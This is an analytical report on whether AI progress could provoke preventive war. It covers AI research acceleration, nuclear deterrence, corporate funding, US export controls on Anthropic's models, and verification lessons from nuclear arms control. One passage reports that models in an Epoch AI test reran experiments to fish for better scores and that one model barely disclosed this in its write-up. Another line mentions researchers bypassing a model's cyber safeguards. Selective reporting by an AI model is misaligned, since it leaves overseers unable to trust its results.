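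The two measures describe much the same progress, but one rises in a straight line and the other rises exponentially. Neither can be converted into bargaining power. If power depends on crossing a threshold, such as being able to break into an enemy's command network, a model only 3 points better than the last could be the first to cross it.

### Research that speeds itself up

People who expect a jump in AI usually imagine something like a nuclear chain reaction. AI models help researchers build better models, which help more with the next ones. As long as people do part of the work, they limit the pace. Suppose AI does its share of research a hundred times as fast as people, who do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes about twice as fast if AI does half the work, about nine times as fast if it does nine tenths, and a hundred times as fast if it does all of it. Steady progress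 in automation could therefore speed up research quite suddenly when AI takes over the last of the work.

A hundredfold increase in the speed of AI research is unrealistic if researchers have to wait for experiments, because a training run takes just as long on the same chips whether a person or an AI designed it. How much this waiting would slow progress is one of the main disagreements about whether AI capabilities would jump suddenly.

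The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

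The central estimate from benchmark scores is 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Outsiders cannot fully check the judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR was more cautious about slightly older models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's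 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of the part of research that people still do. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 percent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

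Both models had also rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that some of the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its write-up. So people had to check everything, which takes up some of the time that automation saves. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training did better but still failed to match it, which suggests that carrying out a good idea is also hard for them.

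Other tests had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which AI agents fell short on research questions without an easily checkable answer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two with the highest index scores, met Epoch's standard for its own employees on real tasks from Epoch's work.

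METR's findings and Epoch's can both be right. AI can double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments while people supply most of the ideas. A sudden jump requires AI to come up with the ideas too, and in Epoch's test the models were bad at that. But the test covered a single method, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have. A jump in the next few years is a serious possibility, but the published evidence does not show one under way.

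Even without a jump, a faster pace can change a rival's decision. In the endless five-step game, the preventing state preferred peace at a discount factor of 0.9 per step. If the steps come twice as fast, the discount factor per step rises to the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949. Counted in these shorter periods, fighting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth at most 9.0, so the same state now attacks. It switches to attacking when growth is about 1.6 times as fast as before, between METR's estimates of 1.4 for all developers and 1.9 for Anthropic. The example's numbers are invented, so they can't be used to predict what real governments would do. But a disagreement of this size between two ways of measuring AI progress could be enough to determine whether a state attacks.

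A rival may see a sudden jump where the company's own researchers see gradual progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed except for a single step. A foreign government that relies on public releases could therefore underestimate progress and then have to correct its estimates all at once.

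### Ideas, factories and armies

Even a very capable model does not make an army stronger until someone puts it to use. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter by James Fearon, whose theory of costly wars underlies the model used here. Fearon imagines an AGI with a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. People would still have to build factories, organize production and settle a thousand small policy questions. The armed forces would then have to make thousands more decisions to fit the new weapon into their operations. The people involved want different things and know things that others do not, and more intelligence does not remove those conflicts.

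Fearon expects the most important military effects to come from using AI to make a country's defense industry far more productive. He thinks this would depend more on the country's government and society than on the AI itself.

Most of the industrial building for the atomic bomb came before the first test. About 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost went into factories and producing fissile material, according to figures that AI Impacts collected. Once a bomb existed, an ordinary heavy bomber could carry it with some modification. Someone watching a bomb program may therefore see large plants before there is any weapon, whereas an AI capability may come years before the drone factories.

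This delay lowers the present value of a power shift. At a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 0.4 is worth 0.36 if it arrives next period but only 0.19 if it arrives in seven periods, which is slightly less than an attack would destroy. But the state that might attack can reconsider as the shift gets closer, so the delay removes its reason to attack only if it uses the time to copy the technology or find a defense against it.

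Cyberattacks are the main exception because they need no new factories. Fearon accepts that AI could greatly strengthen a state's conventional forces, at least for a while, if it let the state disable an enemy's communications and sensors while detecting every intrusion into its own. He does not know whether this is realistic. If both sides could break into each other's systems, he expects this to favor peace slightly, because neither could trust a complicated operation to work.

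Smaller gains also have precedents. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold off Russian advances. Better targeting could similarly help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The delay matters a great deal in this case, because the United States would need time to disperse or protect its missiles. Fearon guesses that once both sides had the technology, it would favor the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground.

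### Why a secure second strike limits the gain

Fearon argues that even a far better army would win little from a nuclear-armed rival. He starts from Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A country that is losing a conventional war can therefore still inflict enormous harm.

If so, the size of an army or economy matters much less than it once did. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Fearon compares war in that era to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. A crisis between nuclear powers is closer to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk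 of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more.

In Fearon's view, AI could undo this only by enabling a first strike that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons or by providing an almost perfect defense against retaliation.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same moment. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody can test in advance. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent AI could reliably estimate the odds, because it would have no data from real attempts. The defender can make the task harder by adding decoys or choosing its moves by secret coin toss. Fearon thinks a perfect defense is even less likely, since the attacker can overwhelm it or go around it.

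From these premises, Fearon concludes that being first to AGI would not bring a leap in military power large enough to justify panic or dangerous policies. He limits the discussion to capabilities one can reason about. If AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, he writes, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary.

The argument bears on Δ only for states with a secure second strike, and that capability protects their vital interests much better than distant or marginal ones. Fearon says a state with better AI might still take marginal territory from a nuclear power, depending on how much each side cares about it.

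### How AI might overcome nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that the first state to control superintelligence could dominate its rivals despite their nuclear weapons. Writers who share this view discuss four main routes to such dominance, which are cyberattack, missile defense, submarine tracking and economic growth.

A cyberattack could prevent nuclear retaliation without destroying any missiles if it cut off the leaders who order it. Fearon replies that governments already isolate much of their command equipment from outside networks and could isolate more. A shutdown would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with bombing or the overthrow of the government. But submarines and mobile launchers have to receive some orders by radio or sound, and an AI might also blackmail or manipulate the people in charge.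 Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, although he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's most serious problems.

Missile defense faces cheaper countermeasures. A state that fears its missiles will be intercepted can use decoys, build missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into its enemy's territory. Russia has responded to American missile defense by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances.

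The most reliable retaliatory weapons today are on submarines, so an AI that could track submarines would weaken deterrence more than a somewhat better missile shield would. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep some of their submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, where an enemy's antisubmarine forces could not reach them. That might work, but it would take a navy longer than a few weeks to arrange.

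Economic growth could make the other three routes more practical. A country whose economy had grown many times larger than its rival's could afford more sensors and interceptors than the rival could counter with decoys. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview, offers the counterexample of North Korea, which resists coercion even though the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times its economic output. This is good evidence that wealth alone does not make a nuclear-armed state obey, but weaker evidence about whether wealth could be used to disarm one, because the United States has never devoted anything close to its full economic strength to finding and destroying North Korea's weapons.

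An attacker could also combine several imperfect methods. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads, and a cyberattack, a first strike and a missile shield each stop 90 percent of the warheads that remain. On average, 0.2 warheads would get through. If each method stopped only 80 percent, the average would be 1.6. A modest overestimate of each method would therefore mean eight times as many warheads getting through as the attacker expected, and the attacker cannot find out which figure is right without starting a nuclear war.

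Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that a leader would have to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons on an untested belief that the attack would succeed completely. The danger of failure would be much more vivid than the benefits of winning, which are unclear. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still lost. But they also warn that rapid AI progress could open "windows of vulnerability" before governments have time to adapt.

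That concession matters because most of Fearon's countermeasures also take time. He is probably right that a disarming strike would remain extremely risky, but it is less certain that every nuclear state could restore its defenses as quickly as AI might weaken them. Fearon thinks a surprise attack in peacetime is less likely than a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

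### How large Δ would be

The disagreement is about how much of what two states dispute the preventing state's nuclear forces would still protect. In the baseline example, Δ is 0.4. If nuclear weapons protect three quarters of what is in dispute from a better army, a comparable improvement affects only the remaining quarter, and Δ falls to 0.1. If AI makes those weapons useless, the investing state's war payoff might instead rise from 0.3 to 0.95. The table keeps C at 0.2 and δ at 0.9.

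| The preventing state's nuclear forces | Δ | δΔ | Net gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect three quarters of what is at stake | 0.10 | 0.090 | −0.110 |
| Protect one third of it | 0.27 | 0.240 | 0.040 |
| Make no difference, as in the baseline | 0.40 | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| Would have made a difference, but AI defeats them | 0.65 | 0.585 | 0.385 |

Fearon's view corresponds to the top row when the dispute concerns a nuclear state's survival or home territory. In a dispute over somewhere like Taiwan, nuclear weapons might protect much less of what is at stake, so Δ could be closer to the baseline even if Fearon is otherwise right. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's view implies a small Δ in the long run, with the risk of a much larger one during a window of vulnerability. A brief advantage can still be worth preventing if the stronger state could use it to take something and keep it. The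 fears in *Superintelligence Strategy* correspond to the bottom row.

A state may attack preventively without being sure which view is correct. If it expects Δ to be either 0.65 or 0.1, it attacks once it puts the probability of the larger value above about 22 percent. Leaders might therefore attack even if they think Fearon is probably right.

The preventing state's nuclear arsenal limits Δ, but the investing state may have nuclear weapons too. These raise C, because an attack on that state could then destroy far more than 0.2. If C is 0.5, the preventing state attacks only when it thinks the chance of the larger shift is above about 83 percent.

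## Investment paid for and directed by firms

A government builds a bomb for the power it brings and earns no money from it, so the gain Δ and the cost k have been enough to model the investing state's choice. AI companies also expect revenue from customers, which makes a threat of attack less likely to stop the work. And because companies make most of the decisions, a threat against their government may have little effect on the people who decide.

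### Who paid for the bomb

The Manhattan Project relied heavily on private companies. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, and Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. But the government chose the work, paid for it and took all the output. DuPont accepted a one-dollar fee above its costs because it did not want a reputation for profiting from war.

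Private suppliers mattered in some later programs too. European firms sold Pakistan and Iraq equipment for enriching uranium, and the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold Libya centrifuges and a bomb design. Governments found these sellers hard to police. But when Libya's government agreed in December 2003 to give up its program, the program ended, because no supplier had a reason to finish the bomb at its own expense.

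### Who pays for frontier AI

AI developers don't need a government customer. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each plan more than $100 billion of capital spending in 2026. Their combined total is more than ten times what the whole Manhattan Project cost in today's money, though some of it has nothing to do with frontier AI.

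The US government is a small customer by comparison. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which together come to less than 1 percent of what Amazon plans to spend in 2026. The government also funds research and military systems that use AI, but it spends far less than the companies do.

In China the state pays a larger share. Analysts at Bank of America estimated in June 2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year (about $84 to $98 billion), with up to 400 billion yuan from the government. The financing of Chinese AI therefore looks somewhat more like that of a bomb program, although companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek train the leading Chinese models.

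### Revenue that an attack would destroy

Debs and Monteiro left revenue out of their model. This report adds it by assuming that the investing state earns revenue R in the second period unless its rival attacks. R is not part of the pie that the two states divide, so adding it doesn't change the rival's payoffs.

An investment that escapes notice now brings a gain worth δ(Δ + R), compared with δΔ in the original game. The investing state receives 0.3 in the first period whether or not its rival attacks, so if attacked it loses only the expected gain and the money it spent. Detection therefore deters investment if (1−p)δ(Δ + R) ≤ k.

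With the baseline numbers and R = 0.15, the investment is worth 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 if it succeeds, compared with 0.36 before. The chance of escaping an attack must now be below 0.05/0.495, or about 10 percent, to deter investment, so the detection probability needed for deterrence rises from about 0.86 to about 0.90.

That small change greatly raises the chance of war between two states that were just inside the peaceful region. At p = 0.88, a state without revenue does not invest, and there is no war. With revenue, it invests with probability 0.91, and the probability of war is 0.83. At p = 0.5, where war was already likely, revenue raises the probability of war only from 0.82 to 0.87.

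Still, future revenue can't defeat deterrence by itself. A state that is certain of being detected and attacked expects to lose all of R, however large it is.

Revenue also pays for programs that no government would fund as weapons. If Δ were only 0.05, its present value of 0.045 would be less than the program's cost of 0.05, so a state seeking only power would not invest. A company expecting revenue of 0.15 would still go ahead. The rival would tolerate this program, since an attack would destroy 0.2 to prevent a loss of 0.045. Commercial AI should therefore produce many small gains in power that rivals tolerate, in addition to any large gain that might provoke an attack.

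### Revenue that comes first

Revenue that arrives before an attack has a stronger effect because the investing state keeps it whatever happens, so it works like a reduction in k. If a program costs 0.05 and earns 0.03 before the rival can strike, the investing state risks only 0.02. If it earns 0.06, the program makes a profit even if the rival attacks.

| Revenue | Detection probability that deters investment |
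|---|---|
| None, as in the baseline | 0.86 |
| 0.15 in the next period, lost in an attack | 0.90 |
| 0.03 before any attack | 0.94 |
| 0.06 before any attack | None |

In the last row, the investing state always invests, so its rival knows the program exists without having to see it. The rival attacks because it gets 1.13 from attacking and 0.97 from waiting, as in the baseline example. Perfect information prevented war in the original game by deterring the investment. Here the state invests regardless, so war follows even though both sides have full information, as it does when an exogenous shift is coming.

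This result depends on the model understating how much an attack would hurt the investing state. In the model, an attacked state loses at most what it spent on the program, compared with peace without a program. If an attack reduced its payoff by another 0.05, a program that had earned 0.06 beforehand would leave the state 0.04 worse off if an attack were certain. Deterrence would then work again once p reached about 0.90. A commercial program is therefore only partly like an exogenous shift, because the threat of a sufficiently damaging attack could still deter it.

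AI companies receive some of their money early, because they sell one model while they develop the next and can use a data center built for training to serve paying customers. Investors' money also limits what the people in charge lose if a training run is stopped. Investors who have already paid for the run bear most of the loss, while the managers and researchers have drawn their salaries.

### Threats that have to pass through a government

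A company has to recover its costs, and it gains little from the national power its models create unless the government pays for that power. With revenue of 0.15 in the next period and nothing in advance, a company that cared only about money would stop once p reached about 0.63. If its managers took the threat seriously, it would be easier to deter than a government that also wanted the power.

Firms may have little reason to heed a rival country's threats. Rivals usually address their threats to governments, and companies have no diplomatic channel for receiving them. A company also doesn't bear most of the harm that a war would do to its country. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei names commercial incentives as a cause of a possible race to the bottom on safety. He runs Anthropic, so he is describing pressures on his own company.

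The government therefore has to pass the threat on by ordering its companies to stop, and its rival has to believe that they will obey. In the baseline example, a preventing state that sees no sign of a program attacks if it thinks the chance of a hidden one is above 56 percent. If it can't observe the companies at all, it holds back only if it thinks the order has at least a 44 percent chance of working. Suppose any one company could cause the whole power shift by itself, and each obeys with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 51 percent with three companies, which is enough to avert an attack, but only 41 percent with four, which is below the 44 percent needed.

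Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing a rule from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to control their developers, and rivals would know whom to blame. It would not give any government more power to enforce its orders.

### What Washington did to Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could take a model off the market in a day. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a letter that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on June 12. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not separate foreign users from American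 ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The letter reportedly followed a warning from another American company. Researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

The department was stretching its legal powers. Mayer Brown could find no earlier case in which the department had treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued. No other agency conducted a review, and the official in charge of export controls told Congress that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

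The order worked despite all of this. On June 26, a second letter allowed some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, the department lifted the remaining controls, DW reported. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the truce that followed as fragile.

However, the order restricted who could use the models but did not tell Anthropic to stop training new ones, and a worried rival would care more about the training. The first outside organizations to get Mythos 5 back were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington had kept a powerful cyber tool for its own side, which is no reason to expect a smaller Δ. The order's ban on foreign employees might have slowed Anthropic's research if it had lasted, but the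 government ended it within two weeks.

### Licensing without a licensing law

The June action came ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. As Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directs national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and design a framework that developers may join voluntarily before releasing a model. Under this pressure, OpenAI soon limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, but said that this should not become the normal process in the long run, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

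The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) still could not establish which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…*). Secrecy may suit a government that wants to bargain with each company separately, but unpublished limits can't reassure a foreign state.

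The US government also had little interest in slowing its AI companies down. In late September, six of them signed a White House accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

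*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would let the government block dangerous training runs and internal uses of a model, as well as public releases. The law would make an American promise to stop a program easier for a rival to believe. At present, the government would have to improvise, as it did in June, and might lose in court.

China's government has fewer legal obstacles. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, its regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's stock offering, which would have been the largest in history. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could sway opinion. But they exempt organizations that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so these rules too mainly govern release.

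The Ant case suggests that Beijing could stop a training run quickly if it wanted to. An American threat against China would therefore be more likely to change what developers do than a Chinese threat against the United States. But Beijing, like Washington, wants its developers to succeed, and outsiders would find it harder to check whether a Chinese company had obeyed an order to stop, so Beijing might be unable to prove that it had enforced one.

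### Whether states would take over first

Private control may be temporary. On this view, no great power would leave a decisive weapon to a company's board, so governments will take charge before AI becomes that powerful, and the standard model will then apply. Nuclear history partly supports this. University scientists did the early research on fission, and the US Army took over the American effort in 1942, three years before the first bomb. The congressional commission that called for a Manhattan Project for AGI had something similar in mind.

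The timing of a government takeover matters a lot if AI grows in steps. In the five-step example, suppose companies take the first steps whatever the rival threatens, and the government then takes over and decides whether to take the rest, knowing that its rival will see every move.

If the government takes over after step two, it stops there and peace holds, because its rival can still credibly threaten to attack over step three. If it takes over after step three, that threat no longer deters it, so the government takes the last two steps as well. A rival that foresees this expects to lose the full 0.36 and attacks before step one.

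A government would therefore have to act while the companies' models were still well short of decisive, and it may not recognize that moment. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) compares today's security officials to their Cold War predecessors, who needed nuclear scientists to explain the technology. Pruet and colleagues wrote it at OpenAI, which has an interest in being consulted, but officials do depend on AI researchers in this way. Unlike the nuclear scientists, who mostly worked for the state, AI researchers mostly work for companies that would lose their independence if they persuaded the government that a takeover was urgent.

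A government takeover would also be hard to carry out and easy to notice. The government would have to pay for computing power that private investors now finance, and keep researchers, many of them foreign, who had not agreed to work for it. A rival that learned of the takeover would probably expect military uses to come first, and might raise its estimate of Δ when it had little time left to attack.

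Evidence up to late 2026 points to closer supervision of private companies. The US government intervened forcefully in June, then returned the models to their owner and asked the industry to regulate itself. A takeover in a later crisis is quite possible, but a rival deciding now could not count on it happening early enough.

### Whether a company's pause could reassure a rival

Since companies control the pace, they might be able to offer the reassurance that governments can't. Anthropic has come closest to testing this. In November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas 2026) reports that the company also moved more than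 100 technical employees from frontier work to other projects, including alignment.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. If one period in the model lasts a year, even a full six weeks would lower the present value of the power shift only from 0.36 to about 0.356, which would hardly affect the rival's calculation.

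Anthropic's second measure, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, may cause a longer delay. Lifland expects the wait, if the company keeps it up, to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a 37-day delay to superintelligence. Both sets of estimates come from a model built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they are not independent.

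A short pause might still be a useful signal of the company's intentions, but only if a company bent on winning would be unlikely to pause. Suppose a rival government puts the chance that a company is racing for a decisive advantage at 70 percent. It thinks a cautious company would announce a short pause 90 percent of the time and a racing company 60 percent of the time, since the announcement is popular and does the company little harm. The announcement would lower the government's estimate only to 61 percent, still above the 56 percent at which it would attack. If pausing hurt a racing company so badly that it would pause only 30 percent of the time, the estimate would fall to 44 percent, and the government would hold back.

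Anthropic's pause did not obviously hurt it. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's price is weak evidence, but investors who expected a serious loss would be unlikely to have bought. Reassigning 100 researchers is a better signal because it takes them away from work that could have helped the company stay ahead.

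Outsiders also have trouble telling whether the pause is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and they could check such a claim, but Beijing would have to decide whether to trust evaluators whom an American company had let in.

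Anthropic did not aim the pause at Beijing either. Amodei writes in the same essay that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he supports keeping export controls on China. Better protection for model weights would make it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing them. Anthropic can also resume in January, and its American competitors have not promised to wait.

Lifland instead proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. The country would give up far more by pausing than one company would by delaying for six weeks, so a rival would have better reason to believe that it is serious. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also lists transparency and technology sharing among the ways to make an attack less attractive than leaving things as they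 are. Companies could help with both, but only a government can offer a rival a pause that covers every company.

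## Civilian value and the difficulty of separating it from military use

Power companies have no use for warheads, but the industry that makes warhead material also produces electricity. Governments have spent seventy years trying to spread nuclear energy without spreading nuclear weapons. Their partial success is the best precedent for separating civilian AI from military AI.

### How governments kept nuclear energy partly apart from weapons

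In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers share their technology for peaceful use. Under the program that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied other countries with research reactors, fuel and training. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverted it to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections, and in return Article IV recognized their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

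Some of this help was used to make bombs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a research reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. Both countries had supplied them for peaceful use.

Separating civilian nuclear power from weapons work has been fairly successful, mainly because power reactors don't need weapons-grade uranium. An ordinary reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons designers want about 90 percent. A country can also buy its fuel abroad and never enrich uranium. Klyman and Piliero report that the United States pursues such arrangements with nearly 50 countries. They conclude that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use that AI lacks.

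Civilian and military uses are much harder to separate at an enrichment plant. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and enriching natural uranium to 4 percent already takes about two thirds of the work needed to reach 90 percent. Klyman and Piliero also say that extracting plutonium from spent fuel has no peaceful purpose, but French power stations run partly on recycled plutonium. So nuclear energy is cleanly separate from weapons only in a country that buys its fuel. A country that makes its own has to let inspectors see what the plant is producing.

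Iran's power plant at Bushehr runs on Russian fuel and worries hardly anyone, but its enrichment plants have caused a dispute lasting more than twenty years. Iran's mission in Vienna maintains that no binding agreement caps enrichment at 3 percent, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on 'inalienable' right to enrichment* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. That is correct as far as the Non-Proliferation Treaty goes, since Article IV doesn't mention enrichment. But the article ties the right to peaceful nuclear energy to the promise not to build weapons, and no enrichment percentage can prove that a government means to keep that promise.

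The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set numerical limits because inspectors could check them. It capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and the stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent, far above what any power station needs.

Military attacks then ended most of the inspections. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit it the next day, but the Israeli and American bombing campaign began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. As of June 2026, the agency had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for almost a year, though it had just resumed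 inspections at Bushehr (IAEA 2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad as part of a deal. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but it lowered p, the chance that outsiders will detect whatever work remains.

### Why states accept some inspections and refuse others

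The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two properties of a technology to explain why states opened their nuclear plants to inspectors but never agreed to inspect one another's satellites. They apply this theory to AI in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on how the equipment looks, how it is made, where it is deployed, and how quickly an owner can convert a civilian version into a military one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the rest of the economy use the technology.

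When distinguishability is low, a state has to inspect a rival closely to catch it cheating. But when integration is also high, an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspections strict enough to detect cheating would reveal more than either state could accept.

In an earlier study they classified 24 weapon technologies, some of which moved from one category to another as they developed.

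| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with little dispute over civilian rockets | Warships and aircraft: treaties that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear fuel production: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Satellites since 1970, drones and cyber weapons: no agreements limiting them |

Rockets show how the military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviets were using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and their space program. The Americans demanded inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. The Americans dropped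 their demand, and the two countries agreed on limits.

Some civilian spacecraft are hard to distinguish from anti-satellite weapons, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers negotiated over anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. Two more rounds of talks in the 1980s also failed.

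Civilian nuclear plants are hard to distinguish from military ones, but nuclear plants have few uses, so inspectors learn little about a country's other activities. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal reactor designs, but not that they would learn much about the West German army. The officials also saw an advantage in being inspected, because Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany had no secret bomb program.

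The study is a limited guide to AI. The dead zone contains only five cases, and the same two scholars classified the technologies and judged why negotiations failed. They also left out technologies that only support weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity, partly because states had seldom needed to limit them. AI is mostly a supporting technology, so the theory applies to it only by analogy.

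Vaynman and Volpe point out that an army could convert a commercial logistics or drone system to military use by retraining its software, perhaps within hours. To verify that this hadn't happened, inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the system, which would expose trade secrets and military weaknesses.

Armed forces already share equipment with ordinary customers. Fortune (2026) reports that important Pentagon networks run on the same commercial cloud services as banks and ride-hailing apps, and the US military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to help identify targets in Iran. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* adds that Ukraine runs its battlefield management system on a public cloud.

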